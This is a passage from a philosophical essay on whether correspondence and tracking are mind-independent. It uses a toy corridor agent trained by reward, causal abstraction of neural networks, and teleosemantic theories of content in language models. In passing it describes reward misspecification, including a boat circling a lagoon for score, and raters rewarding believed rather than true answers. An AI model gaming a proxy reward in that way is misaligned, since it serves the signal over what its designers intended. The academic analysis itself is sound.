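The final state matches the reviewer's wish for odd-numbered cells as necessarily as it matches the designers' wish, so an internal relation can't be what makes the designers' wish the agent's own standard. For Aquinas, that depends on who caused the agent, and the contents of the two wishes don't determine who did.

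### Tracking

When the coin is in cell 5, the agent that tends to move right wherever the coin is (*b* = 4, *w* = 0) and the agent that steps towards the coin (*b* = 0, *w* = 4) can produce identical logs. Only the second agent's output tracks the coin, so the features of the output and the coin do not determine whether the output tracks the coin.

Tracking is still not internal if we add the agent's parameters to the features we hold fixed. The parameters settle how the agent will respond to *c*, the number that is supposed to give the coin's direction, but not whether *c* comes from the coin. If a fault leaves *c* stuck at +1, the second agent keeps its parameters, the coin is still in cell 5, and the agent still walks to it. But the agent no longer tracks the coin, because it would go right even if someone moved the coin to cell 1. The fault has removed the causal connection between the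 coin and the agent's input without changing the parameters, the output or the coin.

Treating the program, its input and the coin as one large system, whose nature would then include the missing connection, does not eliminate the external relation. The reply to Lewis applies again, because a system described as *having its input connected to the coin* already contains that relation.

Some philosophers would resist this classification because they think that every relation is internal, a view that Tugby describes as a recent trend. Simons, Heil and Lowe have suggested that even distances are internal relations, holding between points or regions of space and time or between events. If they hold between points, each point must have its distances from all the others essentially, so that it could not have existed at any other distance from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects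 that in general relativity the structure of spacetime depends on the matter in it. Moving something by a millimetre would alter that structure throughout the universe, so on this view no point would be the same as before. A defender of internal causal relations would similarly have to say that it is in this coin's nature to affect this agent's input. That is hard to believe in the case of the stuck input, since the coin is exactly the same coin before and after the fault.

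Tracking is an external relation, but that doesn't make it depend on a mind. Distance is the standard example of an external relation, and Russell defended such relations partly so that he could accept scientific claims about space and time literally. The fault in the program breaks the connection as soon as it occurs, even if no one notices. So neither a match nor tracking needs someone to compare the terms. The terms' features settle whether they match, while tracking also requires a causal link.

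### Whether a wish has its content intrinsically

The argument about match relied on treating the content of a wish as a feature like height. But Armstrong's definition requires *intrinsic* features, and a serious objection is that content isn't intrinsic.

Suppose two laboratories run separate copies of the corridor program. Each has one designer, and the two designers are intrinsically identical, down to the last brain cell. Each thinks "let it reach the coin" about the agent in her own laboratory. The agent in the first laboratory reaches the coin, and the agent in the second does not. The first agent's success fulfils the first designer's wish but not the second's, so what the designers want depends partly on which program each has been dealing with. Hilary Putnam and others argued from the 1970s on that much of our thought depends on our surroundings in this way.

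If they are right, match is not internal when we take the designer as its second term. We could respond by taking the content itself as the term instead. The content that this agent end up at this coin could not have been a different content, so it has its conditions of satisfaction essentially, and they settle which final states satisfy it. The external relation is then between the designer and the content, since her history with the program helps determine that she wants this and not something else. This response requires us to accept contents as things in their own right, in addition to the people who have them.

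Someone who finds such things suspicious can keep the wish as the term and relax the definition, so that F and G no longer have to be intrinsic. But the definition still has to exclude any feature that already includes the relation it is supposed to settle. Otherwise it becomes empty. If "being west of Edinburgh" counts as one of Glasgow's features, for example, then Glasgow's features settle that it is west of Edinburgh. Russell made the same complaint about "greater than M".

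The content of the designers' wish passes this test. The wish already had that content in the evening, before there was any final state to compare with it, and would have had it even if the agent had gone the other way. We can say completely what the designers want without saying whether they get it, but we can't say that Glasgow is west of Edinburgh without saying how the two are related.

On either response, match is internal only conditionally. The final state and the wish's content together settle whether they match, but external facts, such as which program the designer was working on, may help to fix that content. These facts concern the designer's past and surroundings, and a person who later compares the log with the wish doesn't supply them.

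The objection is stronger if a wish has no definite content until somebody interprets it, which may be partly true in the case of the two coins. But the interpreter supplies only the content, and the match still follows from that content and the final state. The final state may need an interpreter too, since a computer's memory contains patterns of electric charge rather than cells and coins, and calling a pattern "the agent in cell 5" requires a rule that pairs patterns with places.

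## Whether a correspondence exists before someone chooses a mapping

The rule that pairs patterns of charge in a computer with cells of the corridor is a *mapping*, which pairs the states of one thing with the states of another. The strongest modern argument that the mind supplies correspondence is that, if any mapping is allowed, almost anything corresponds to almost anything else, so two things seem to correspond only once somebody has picked a mapping. Auriol needed a disputed premise about accidents to reach his version of this conclusion, but the modern argument starts from undisputed mathematics.

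### Newman's objection to Russell

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Russell claimed that we can know the structure of the parts of the world nobody perceives, but none of their qualities. The mathematician Newman replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928) that we would then know almost nothing about them.

He defined two systems as having the same structure if we can pair their members one to one so that two members of the first stand in its relation exactly when their partners stand in the second's relation. For example, we can draw a dot for each person in a group and join two dots whenever the two people know each other. The drawing has the same structure as the group, even though being joined by a line is a different relation from knowing someone.

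Take any set *A* and any structure, which we can think of as a set *B* with a relation S among its members. Suppose *A* and *B* have the same number of members.

1. Since the sets are the same size, there is a one-to-one pairing *f* that gives each member *x* of *A* a partner *f*(*x*) in *B*.
2. Define a relation R on *A* by saying that *x* has R to *y* exactly when *f*(*x*) has S to *f*(*y*).
3. It follows from this definition that *A* with R has the same structure as *B* with S.

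The proof uses only the size of *A*, and we can leave out any extra members. So if we know only that *some* relation gives the unperceived world a certain structure, we know at most how many things that world contains. *Is Structure Not Enough* likewise says that only this number would remain for us to discover by experience.

The corridor has five cells, which we can pair with five labels, *p*, *q*, *r*, *s* and *t*. There are five choices of label for cell 1, four for cell 2, and so on, which gives 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 pairings. If we pair cells 1 to 5 with *r*, *p*, *t*, *q* and *s*, in that order, we can carry over the relation "immediately to the left of", so that *r* has it to *p*, *p* to *t*, *t* to *q*, and *q* to *s*. The labels then have the structure of a corridor. Each of the 120 pairings gives them this structure, but through a different relation, because each puts the labels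 in a different order. We could carry over any other structure on five things just as easily. Five things form 25 ordered pairs, counting each thing with itself, so there are 2²⁵, or 33,554,432, possible two-place relations among them, and the labels can carry every one.

Newman also stated a limit to this result, since a claim about structure is informative when it concerns a definite relation. If we fix the relation among the labels in advance as "immediately before in the alphabet", only one of the 120 pairings matches the left-to-right order of the cells to the order of the labels. And if five people sit at a round table, no pairing of cells with people matches "next to" in the corridor to "next to" at the table, because everyone at the table has two neighbours but cells 1 and 5 have only one. Newman's result shows that we can always find *some* relation that corresponds to a given one,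 but not that two given relations correspond.

Russell could have answered that R must be a real relation and not just a list of pairs. Newman considered this reply using four objects named *a*, α, β and γ. The relation "having a name from a different alphabet" links *a* to each of the others and links nothing else, just as a list of those pairs would, but it is more than a list. We might then say that this relation is trivial and that R has to be *important*. Newman objected that we would have to compare the importance of relations while knowing only which things they link. Importance would then have to be one of the basic qualities of the world, which he thought absurd.

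### Permuting what words refer to

Hilary Putnam applied a similar construction to language in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). We can choose any permutation, which is a rule that rearranges things, and let each name refer to whatever the rule puts in place of its usual bearer. If we change what the predicates apply to in the same way, every sentence keeps its truth value. In a world that contains only Simmias and Socrates, for example, we can let each man's name refer to the other and let "taller" mean shorter. "Simmias is taller than Socrates" then means that Socrates is shorter than Simmias, which is true in the same circumstances as before.

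This proves that the truth of whole sentences, even in every possible circumstance, does not settle what their words refer to, but something else might. Perhaps "Simmias" refers to Simmias because our use of the name goes back causally to him. Putnam replied that this only adds more sentences to our theory, and that we can reinterpret "causally" too. David Lewis answered in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984) that the causal connection itself has to hold, and that this is different from requiring a sentence about it to be true. Lewis seems to be right, because when a fault cuts the connection between the coin and the corridor agent's input, the agent stops tracking the coin, whatever the word "connection" refers to.

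### The rock and the wall

Shagrir reports that Putnam claimed, in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), that every physical system meeting minimal conditions implements every finite automaton. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and rules for moving between them.

We can apply the method to a rock, whose total physical state is always changing slightly. Say the rock is in states *s*₁, *s*₂ and *s*₃ in three successive seconds, and the corridor agent is in cells 3, 4 and 5 in its successful run. If we pair *s*₁ with cell 3, *s*₂ with cell 4 and *s*₃ with cell 5, the rock has gone through the agent's run. If we pair the same states with cells 3, 2 and 1, it has gone through a run to the left. If an automaton is in the same state in the first and third seconds, we can pair that state with "*s*₁ or *s*₃". In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*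 (1990), John Searle similarly said that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules had the same structure as the program. He concluded that computation is something observers assign to physical things, not a feature of the things themselves.

The construction shows only that the rock's states can be paired with the record of a run. *Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop 2002) defends this weaker claim, arguing that over a limited time every open system implements the trace of an automaton executing its program. But a program also determines what would have happened with a different input, and the construction gives the rock nothing that corresponds to this.

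### Goodman on similarity

Nelson Goodman argued in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972) that calling two things similar is uninformative until we name a respect in which they are similar. One of his reasons is that if belonging to any given set counts as a property, every pair of things shares the same number of properties. Among the five cells, eight sets contain both cell 1 and cell 2, because each of the other three cells can be in or out, and 2³ = 8. Eight sets also contain both cell 1 and cell 5. By this count, neighbouring cells have no more in common than the two ends of the corridor. To get a different result, we have to treat some properties as more important than others, and which ones we choose often depends on our purposes. In Goodman's example of luggage at an airport, a pilot cares about weight and a passenger about who owns each bag.

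His argument is convincing about similarity in general, but it doesn't affect comparisons in a specified respect. Designers who want the agent to be where the coin is have already specified one, namely location.

### Kripke's "quus"

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke raised the deeper problem of whether a thought can name a respect at all. He defined a function called *quus*. If *x* and *y* are both less than 57, *x* quus *y* is their sum, and otherwise it is 5. Suppose a woman who has only ever added numbers below 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that she has always meant quus by "plus", so she should have answered 5.

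Her past answers fit both functions. The sceptic argues that her dispositions don't determine which one she meant either, because they cover only a limited range of numbers and include tendencies to make mistakes. They also concern what she would answer rather than what she should answer. The sceptic concludes that no fact about her makes it true that she meant plus.

We can define a similar function for the corridor, in which "reach the quoin" means to reach the coin if it is in cell 5, and otherwise to reach cell 5. If the designers have only thought about coins in cell 5, all their thoughts fit "quoin" as well as "coin", and on the sceptic's reading the agent did what they wanted in the test. Similarly, many reward functions can fit one agent's behaviour, and many contents can fit one history of selection.

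Kripke's example proves that a finite record of use is compatible with more than one rule. Philosophers still dispute whether something else about a person settles which rule she follows. Even if nothing does, as the sceptic claims, this does not support the view that correspondence comes from a comparing mind. If no fact about the designers makes their wish concern coins rather than quoins, no fact about the person reading the log makes her judgment concern coins either. She also could not choose a mapping, because she would have to mean that mapping and not another that agrees with it in every case she has considered. Kripke's own solution, which he found in Wittgenstein, appeals to a community's agreement in how it uses words. Correctness then depends on people's shared practice rather than on anyone's act of comparing two things.

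### Restricting mappings by causal structure

One reply to these arguments is that not every mapping should count. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, argues that Putnam's argument fails but shows the need for a better account of implementation. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) describe his solution in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. An automaton's state has several components, and a physical system implements the automaton only if we can divide the system into corresponding parts whose causal relations mirror the automaton's rules. The rock fails this test because no part of it corresponds to the coin. If the coin had been in cell 1, a program that seeks the coin would have sent the agent left, but the rock would have gone through the same states anyway.

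This restriction also helps with the corridor program. At the end of the failed test, the program has 5 stored for the agent's cell and 1 for the coin's. Someone who wants to call the test a success could read the coin's number in the usual way but choose a new mapping for the agent's number. Twenty-four one-to-one mappings (4!) assign the agent's 5 to cell 1, where the coin is.

Most of these mappings don't fit the way the program works, because they make the agent jump between distant cells in a single step. Only two of the 120 always keep its steps between neighbouring cells: the usual mapping and its mirror image, which swaps cell 1 with cell 5 and cell 2 with cell 4. The mirror image turns the failed test into a success only if we apply it to one of the two numbers and read the other in the usual way. But the program hands over the coin when the two numbers are equal, and in the designers'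 corridor the agent gets the coin exactly when it is in the coin's cell, so we have to use the same mapping for both numbers. Whichever of the two mappings we use, the agent and the coin end up at opposite ends, so the test was a failure.

The two readings disagree, however, about whether the agent went *right*. Someone has to decide which end of the corridor is the right-hand one, for example by choosing how the program draws the corridor on a screen. Designers who want the agent to reach the right-hand end need this convention, but once they have it, no comparison they make can put the agent there.

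The causal restriction is mostly independent of the mind, since what the program would have done if the coin had been elsewhere doesn't depend on who is asking. But it doesn't always leave a single answer. Shagrir argues that the available theories of implementation allow one system to implement several complex automata at once. This isn't a problem, because a thing can have several structures, just as it can have both a height and a weight.

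### Natural properties and simplicity

Lewis proposed a different restriction in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983). He held that some properties, such as mass and charge, are *natural*, meaning that things that share them really resemble each other. Other properties are as arbitrary as being on a list. If only natural relations count, we can dismiss most of the relations constructed in Newman's proof. Lewis also thought that naturalness helps determine what people mean, so "plus" is a better candidate than "quus" for what the woman in Kripke's example means.

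Lewis held that naturalness lies entirely in things and doesn't depend on anyone's interests. This is close to the idea that Newman called absurd. Lewis replied that philosophers need the distinction between more and less natural properties anyway, for instance to explain what laws of nature are. But the distinction doesn't fit artifacts very well. Being in cell 5 of a simulated corridor is much less natural than having mass or charge. It is more natural than a state defined by listing moments in a rock's history, but the difference is one of degree.

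Also, people can want unnatural things. If the reviewer who hoped for odd-numbered cells had wanted the agent to finish in cell 1, 3 or 4, an agent that finished in cell 4 would have done what she wanted, though those cells have nothing special in common. So a match can't require the wanted property to be natural. Naturalness can at most help settle what someone wants when her words and past don't settle it.

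We might instead prefer the simplest mapping, but which mapping is simplest depends partly on the language we use. Goodman invented the word "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green and to other things if they are blue. In a language that has "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" as basic words, "green" needs the complicated definition. To that extent, whoever compares the outputs with the objectives supplies the restriction on mappings.

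However, changing the language doesn't remove every difference between the mappings. We can write the usual mapping for the corridor program in five lines before any run, and use it for every run afterwards. To write a mapping for the rock, we must already know the agent's path and add a new line for each moment. The information about where the agent goes is in our table, not in the rock. This is a good reason to say that the rock does not implement the program, whatever language we describe it in.

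### Mapping neural networks to algorithms

Researchers who study the inside of neural networks have run into the same problem. Suppose a network receives two pairs of items and has to output "yes" if both pairs contain identical items or if neither does. One algorithm first checks whether the items in each pair are identical, then compares the two results.

To test whether the network implements this algorithm, researchers run the network on one input and record the internal numbers that they think represent the result for the first pair. They then insert those numbers while the network processes another input, and check whether its answer matches the algorithm's answer when the result for the first pair is replaced in the same way. The proportion of matches is the *interchange intervention accuracy*. This method is part of causal abstraction, a framework that requires the algorithm and the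 network to respond to interventions in corresponding ways.

A network may spread a result over many neurons, so researchers often convert the numbers in a layer with a reversible function called an *alignment map*, make the swap, and then convert back. *Parasite Features* (2026) describes both this version and the stricter one, which works directly with sets of neurons. Most studies allow only linear alignment maps, which do little more than rotate the space of possible values.

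Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved what happens if any reversible function is allowed. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that they could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as all finite texts could.
- Different inputs always produce different internal states, in every layer.
- In every layer, for each possible answer, some internal state leads to that answer.
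- The network is large enough to give each step of the algorithm a neuron of its own, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task correctly.

Under these assumptions, the network counts as implementing every algorithm for the task. The last assumption limits the theorem to algorithms that give the same answers as the network, which is easy to miss when people summarise the result as "any algorithm fits any network".

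The proof resembles Newman's. Because the inputs are countable, there are more than enough real numbers for the alignment map to make each single converted number identify the whole state it came from, including the input. Swapping numbers between two runs then usually produces a combination that never occurs when the network runs normally. The map can convert each such combination back into any unused internal state, so it can be built to use one that leads to the answer the algorithm requires. The alignment map contains the algorithm's answers, just as the table for the rock contains the agent's path. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting and point out that the theorem does not guarantee that anyone can learn such a map from limited data.

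Experiments show that people can sometimes learn a mapping between an algorithm and a network. On the task with four items, linear maps fitted the two-step algorithm much worse in the network's third layer than in earlier layers, but non-linear maps were almost perfectly accurate in every layer. The most complex maps scored over 80% even on untrained networks with random parameters. A third algorithm, which begins by copying the first item, stayed at about 50% with every kind of map.

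Sutter and colleagues also tested language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. The models had to name the recipient at the end of a sentence in which one of two people gives something to the other. Only the two largest models learned to do this. Yet non-linear maps matched an algorithm for the task to randomly initialised models of every size with 100% accuracy. This result goes beyond the theorem, which does not cover the randomly initialised models because they can't solve the task.

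Another experiment used networks whose algorithm was known. The formulas (*a* and *b*) or (*b* and *c*), and *b* and (*a* or *c*), always give the same answer but suggest different intermediate steps. The researchers trained some networks to use the first formula's steps and others to use the second's. With linear maps, the right algorithm scored perfectly in the layer trained to hold those steps, while the wrong one scored around 75% in the first group of networks and 65% in the second. With non-linear maps, the two algorithms scored almost the same. This is good evidence that unrestricted maps can hide a real difference between networks. It is weaker evidence that linear maps are right in general, because the researchers had trained these networks to keep the intermediate results in particular neurons, where a simple map would find them.

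Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and connect it with Putnam's and Searle's arguments. They are willing to say that a network implements every algorithm the theorem allows, because we can, at least in principle, use the alignment map to control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every true claim of this kind *explains* what the network does. We usually want to predict how a system will behave with new inputs or after more training, and an arbitrary map helps little with that. They say the appropriate restriction on maps depends on what we want to explain and may differ between kinds of system and task. They also emphasise how hard the maps were to learn, but this is true mainly of the algorithm that copies the first item, and non-linear maps for the other algorithms did very well.

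Their view makes the restriction depend partly on the comparer's interests, since someone has to decide which new cases matter. But the comparer does not decide the results in those cases. In Sutter and colleagues' earlier tests, the sentences were new but the names were not, and the random models passed. The researchers then chose to train alignment maps on sentences with one set of names and test them with another. They could not find a map that worked for the random model, while the trained model still gave a perfect score with a non-linear map and a fairly high one with a linear map.

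## Tracking as a causal and historical relation

Because tracking is an external relation, the features of an agent's steps and of the coin do not determine whether the steps track the coin. Philosophers who have tried to explain what does determine it appeal to what would have happened in other circumstances, to causes, or to a thing's history, none of which requires an interpreter.

### What would have happened otherwise

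Robert Nozick used the word "track" for a relation between beliefs and facts. In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), he proposed that a person knows something if it is true, she believes it, and her belief meets two further conditions:

- If it had been false, she would not have believed it.
- If it had been true in slightly different circumstances, she would still have believed it.

We can apply the same conditions to things without beliefs. Suppose a thermostat set to 20 degrees has turned on the heating in a room at 17 degrees. If the room had been warm, the heating would have been off. If the room had been just as cold but somebody had moved a chair, the heating would still have been on. So the heating tracks the cold. A thermostat stuck in the "on" position meets the second condition but not the first, because it would have heated a warm room too. The corridor agent with *b* = 4 and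 *w* = 0 is like the stuck thermostat, because it would have gone right wherever the coin was.

The agent's final position does track the location of the corridor's right-hand end. If the corridor had seven cells, the agent would have continued to cell 7, because only the wall stops it. Its individual steps, however, depend on neither the end nor the coin.

Nozick's conditions alone don't guarantee that an output varies *because of* the thing it tracks. Suppose the program picks a cell at random, puts the coin there, and separately sends the agent the number of that cell. If the program had put the coin elsewhere, the agent would have gone elsewhere. But if someone moved the coin by hand after the start, the agent would still go to the old cell, so it tracks the program's choice rather than the coin. To test for tracking, we have to imagine changing the coin's position while keeping its earlier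 causes fixed.

Nozick's conditions also allow one response to track many things. Philosophers often discuss a frog that snaps at anything small, dark and moving. In a pond where only flies are like that, the frog's snap tracks flies, but it also tracks small dark moving things and patterns of light on the frog's retina. If a researcher flicks beads at the frog in a laboratory, its snap no longer tracks flies. Nothing in the conditions makes flies the right things to snap at, though we may want to say that the frog has made a mistake about the bead.

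### Indicators and functions

Fred Dretske's account allows for mistakes. He began with a relation he called indication. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, a state indicates a condition if, in certain background circumstances, the condition has a probability of one when the state occurs. For example, the bending of a metal strip in a thermostat indicates that the room is cold, as long as nobody holds ice against it. Indication can't be mistaken, because a strip that bends in a warm room does not indicate cold. Dretske therefore distinguished what a state indicates from what it has the *function* of indicating. A state gets this function when some process recruits it to control behaviour because of what it indicates.

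In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) describes a bird that pecks at a red pellet while exploring and finds it tasty. Learning then connects the visual state that accompanies red pellets to pecking, partly because the state accompanies them. If a red bead later causes the same state, the bird misrepresents the bead as a pellet. In a thermostat, by contrast, engineers connected the strip to the heating. Dretske thought that genuine action required learning, which would exclude the thermostat. Daniel Dennett objected that it isn't clear why evolution or design could not play the same role as learning.

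Dretske's account needs a theory of functions. Defenders of accounts like his usually favour the *etiological* theory. On this theory, a thing's function is whatever earlier things of its type did that explains why the type persisted. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive, so only pumping is the heart's function. A diseased heart that can't pump still has this function, which is why we can say it is failing.

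Not every effect that keeps a thing in place is its function. If a man grips an electrified pole and the current prevents him from letting go, letting electricity run through him is not the function of his grip. Larry Wright conceded that his early version of the theory implied that it was. Many later versions therefore require selection, though not always over evolutionary time. Some count learning as selection, and Garson has argued that selective retention can be enough without any copying. This matters for neural networks because training usually adjusts one set of parameters rather than copying selected sets from a population.

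Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander both use functions of this kind to explain what a state represents, but they disagree about the frog. Millikan considers the prey-catching system, which *uses* the state. That system helped past frogs only when there was food where they snapped, so on her account the state means that frog food is present. Neander instead considers the visual system, which *produces* the state. It responds to size, darkness and movement but not to nutritional value, and selection can't favour a sensitivity that no frog had, so she thinks the state means that something small, dark and moving is present. A frog that snaps at a bead is mistaken on Millikan's account but not on Neander's, though Neander can still count a brain-damaged frog as mistaken when it tries to catch the experimenter's hand.

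### From the designers' wish to the agent's steps

For the corridor agent, the relevant history begins with the designers' objective, which led to the training signal. That signal shaped the parameters, which produce the outputs. The outputs' dependence on the objective can fail at any of these steps.

The designers attached the reward to the coin because they wanted the agent to reach it. This link between what they wanted and what they rewarded can fail through a slip, such as rewarding arrival in cell 4, or through a poor stand-in, such as the score in the boat race. It can also fail by omission, as when no reward depends on what the designers wanted for coins outside cell 5.

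The parameters depend on the reward, because a reward on the left would have made the agent less likely to go right. But with the coin always on the right, training leaves the difference between *b* and *w* unchanged. Suppose one agent starts with *b* = 2 and *w* = −2, and another with *b* = −2 and *w* = 2. At first, both step right half the time. If training adds 2 to each parameter, the first agent ends with *b* = 4 and *w* = 0, and ignores the coin. The second ends with *b* = 0 and *w* = 4, and goes wherever the coin is. The two agents can have had the same rewards and updates, so the difference between them comes entirely from their starting parameters.

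The outputs depend on the parameters, the input and chance. An agent that steps right 98% of the time gets from cell 3 to cell 5 without a wrong turn only about 96% of the time. The input can also fail, as when *c* sticks at +1.

When the first agent walks to cell 5 in the test, its steps are caused indirectly by the designers' wish for the coin, but a causal chain need not preserve every feature of its first cause. The designers' wish and their reward rule were both about the coin, but the updates only made the rewarded steps more likely, and those were steps to the right.

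### What training selected for

We might say that training selected the first agent for reaching the coin, for going right, or for getting reward. In each successful trial, going right brought the agent to the coin, reaching the coin produced the reward, and the reward made further steps to the right more likely.

Jerry Fodor raised a similar problem about the frog. If flies and small dark moving things always coincide, snapping at one is as useful as snapping at the other, so he argued that we can't use selection to determine which of them the frog represents. The standard reply is that selection *for* a property requires the property to contribute causally. This excludes some candidates. If cell 5 had a green floor that affected neither the reward nor the agent's input, training would not have selected for reaching green floors. But going right, reaching the coin and getting the reward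 all contributed.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a biological case of the same kind. A gene changes the shape of an antelope's haemoglobin, which increases its uptake of oxygen. The antelope can then move to higher ground, where better pasture makes it healthier and more likely to reproduce. Selection favoured the gene for all these effects, so something other than selection has to single out one of them as the gene's function.

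Millikan's approach favours the coin, because going right contributed to the agent's success only when the coin was on the right. But critics object that her approach includes too many conditions in what is represented. A fly helps a frog only if the fly isn't infected and no crow is standing nearby, yet the frog surely doesn't represent the absence of crows.

Another objection comes from Paul Pietroski's story about the kimu, imaginary colour-blind creatures. A mutation makes some of them enjoy seeing red, so they climb a hill each morning to look at the sunrise. This saves them from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the state that red causes in them means that there are fewer snorf in that direction. Yet the kimu may be unable to recognise a snorf, and they would eagerly join a crowd of snorf if someone planted a red flag there. Millikan accepts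 this result and says we should distinguish what a state represents from what causes it. A follower of hers could similarly say that the first agent is supposed to reach the coin even though it can't detect the coin.

On Neander's approach, by contrast, the two agents may have different functions despite having had the same rewards. The first agent's *w* rose from −2 to 0, so the coin's being on the right never made it more likely to go right during training. Training can't have selected it for a response to the coin that it never had, so at most it selected for going right. The second agent's *w* was positive throughout, so its steps to the right were partly responses to the coin, and training could have selected it for responding that way. Assigning them different functions is defensible, because they worked differently all along, but it means a record of the rewards doesn't settle what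 training selected for.

Even for the second agent, we could say that training selected it for responding to *c*, the number in its input, rather than to the coin. Dretske raised this problem with ocean bacteria whose tiny magnets guide them down to oxygen-free sediment. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them upwards to their deaths. We could then say either that their magnets misrepresented where the sediment is or that they correctly indicated local magnetic north. Neander's solution is to ask which response is a means to the other. The agent responds to the coin by responding to *c*, not the other way round, so the coin is the target. However, her theory is meant for perception and is hard to extend to thoughts about tomorrow, for example, since tomorrow can't cause anything today.

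Reward is a less informative candidate. Like reproduction in the antelope's case, it is the last stage of everything that this kind of training strengthens, so saying that training selected for reward doesn't distinguish the corridor agent from the boat that circles a lagoon. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists as one of the field's dogmas the hypothesis that all goals can be thought of as maximising a reward signal.

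Other philosophers combine the candidates or revise the theory. Nicholas Agar proposes that the frog represents small, dark, moving food. Artiga argues in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* that existing solutions fail, and defends a version he calls "explanation-based teleosemantics". Dennett sees no problem with leaving the content indeterminate in such cases, and David Papineau thinks it is indeterminate in creatures without separate beliefs and desires.

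Dennett and Papineau's position seems the most plausible for the first corridor agent. The agent's training never separated going right from reaching the coin, so there may be no fact about which of the two the training was for. This indeterminacy comes from the agent's history, not from how anyone looks at it. The designers could have reduced it by sometimes putting the coin elsewhere, as Langosco and colleagues did in CoinRun. But anyone who insists that the original training was *really* about the coin is supplying an answer that the selection history doesn't contain.

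### A network with the same parameters by chance

Suppose a fault fills part of a computer's memory with random numbers, which happen to form a copy of the corridor program with *b* = 0 and *w* = 4. Nobody trained or designed this copy, but it goes to the coin just as the second agent does.

In 1987, Donald Davidson imagined a similar accident on a larger scale, in which a chance collision of particles produces Swampman, a physical duplicate of Davidson. Swampman would talk like Davidson, and Davidson's friends would notice no difference. But Swampman has no history of selection or learning. The etiological theory therefore implies that his organs have no functions, and theories like Millikan's and Neander's imply that his brain states have no content, which many people find hard to believe.

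The accidental corridor agent tracks the coin in the same causal sense as the trained one, since moving the coin would change its steps, whatever the origin of its parameters. But on the historical accounts it has no function, so it has no standard of its own by which its behaviour could count as an error. If *c* sticks at +1 and both agents walk away from a coin in cell 1, the trained agent may have malfunctioned, but the accidental one has not.

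Defenders of historical accounts have several replies to the view that Swampman must have thoughts. Neander argues that our intuitions are unreliable here, because in nature nothing so intricately organised arises without selection or design. Dretske imagines that a storm in a junkyard creates a duplicate of his old car, except that its "fuel gauge" doesn't respond to the fuel. He says we have no basis for calling the gauge broken, since nobody designed it to do anything. Millikan and Neander also compare content with water. A liquid that looked and tasted like water but wasn't H₂O would not be water, and Swampman's states might similarly look like thoughts without being thoughts.

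Fodor objected that science should classify things by their causal powers, and that Swampman's are the same as Davidson's. But biologists count a dialysis patient's failing kidneys as kidneys, although the organs lack the usual powers. Consciousness is a harder problem for the historical accounts. If Swampman's brain is enough to give him a sensation of red, it presumably seems to him that he sees something red, and that looks like a state with content. Dretske avoids this conclusion by denying that Swampman is conscious.

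Chance duplicates are less far-fetched for simple programs than for people. The second corridor agent is partly a product of chance, because its sensitivity to the coin came from its starting numbers. A network that begins by chance can also acquire a history later. If engineers generate a thousand random networks and retain one because it reaches the coin, then on the broader view of selection that network could acquire a function from then on.

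### Content in language models

Language models usually go through two kinds of training. In pre-training, the model predicts the next word or part of a word in existing texts, and the procedure adjusts its parameters to make the actual continuation more probable. In fine-tuning, developers often ask people to rank the model's answers, train a second model to predict these rankings, and use its predictions as a reward. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) argues that this training can give a model's internal states and outputs meaning of their own, so that human readers don't supply it all. The paper does not claim that the models understand anything.

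They think a mapping between a model's states and the world is not enough, because such mappings are too easy to find. A state must also carry information about something through a causal connection, and learning or selection must have given it a function that involves that thing. They think language models can meet the causal requirement through the people who wrote the training texts. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium, but we can think about it because others have told us about it. A language model adds another link to this causal chain.

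The function is harder to establish, since predicting the next word concerns only text. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that fine-tuning can add a function that concerns the world, because the raters' instructions typically include truthfulness. A false statement then fails a standard set by the model's own training. The model can have this function without being accurate, just as a prey animal's alarm response has the function of detecting predators even though it often misfires, because a false alarm does less harm than a missed predator.

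On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, systems that seem more closely connected to the world may have less claim to meaning. CLIP learns to match images with captions, but nothing in its training sets a standard of truth about the world. SayCan uses a language model to direct a robot, but its developers did not train the language model on whether the robot's actions succeeded. They suggest more tentatively that examples in a prompt can temporarily give a model a function that concerns the world, such as matching names of colours to their numerical codes.

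*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) similarly distinguishes pre-training from fine-tuning on human feedback. In pre-training, only the probability of a continuation drives the updates, although probable continuations are often also appropriate. Fine-tuning can create tasks that include tracking the truth.

The corridor example suggests a difficulty with this view. Raters can reward only what they believe to be true. When their beliefs are correct, giving true answers earns the same reward as giving answers that raters believe, just as reaching the coin earned the same reward as moving right. When their beliefs are wrong, the two earn different rewards, but the false answer is the one rewarded. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply, as Millikan does about the frog, that raters' beliefs usually depend on the facts, so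 truth contributed to the reward even if the model responded only to signs of what raters accept. This reply is reasonable, but it leaves the same indeterminacy as in the frog case. In a later post for the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière note that language models are now more often part of systems that use tools. Rewards that depend on whether a tool worked would rely less on raters' beliefs.

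*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues that selection-based theories can't explain how representation first arises, because they explain what states mean only in a system that already uses them in an organised way. This is a serious problem for explaining how a network that starts with random parameters comes to represent something, but a selection-based theory could still be right about the finished network. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière about which kind of connection to the world matters, but holds that the grounding problem remains unsolved.

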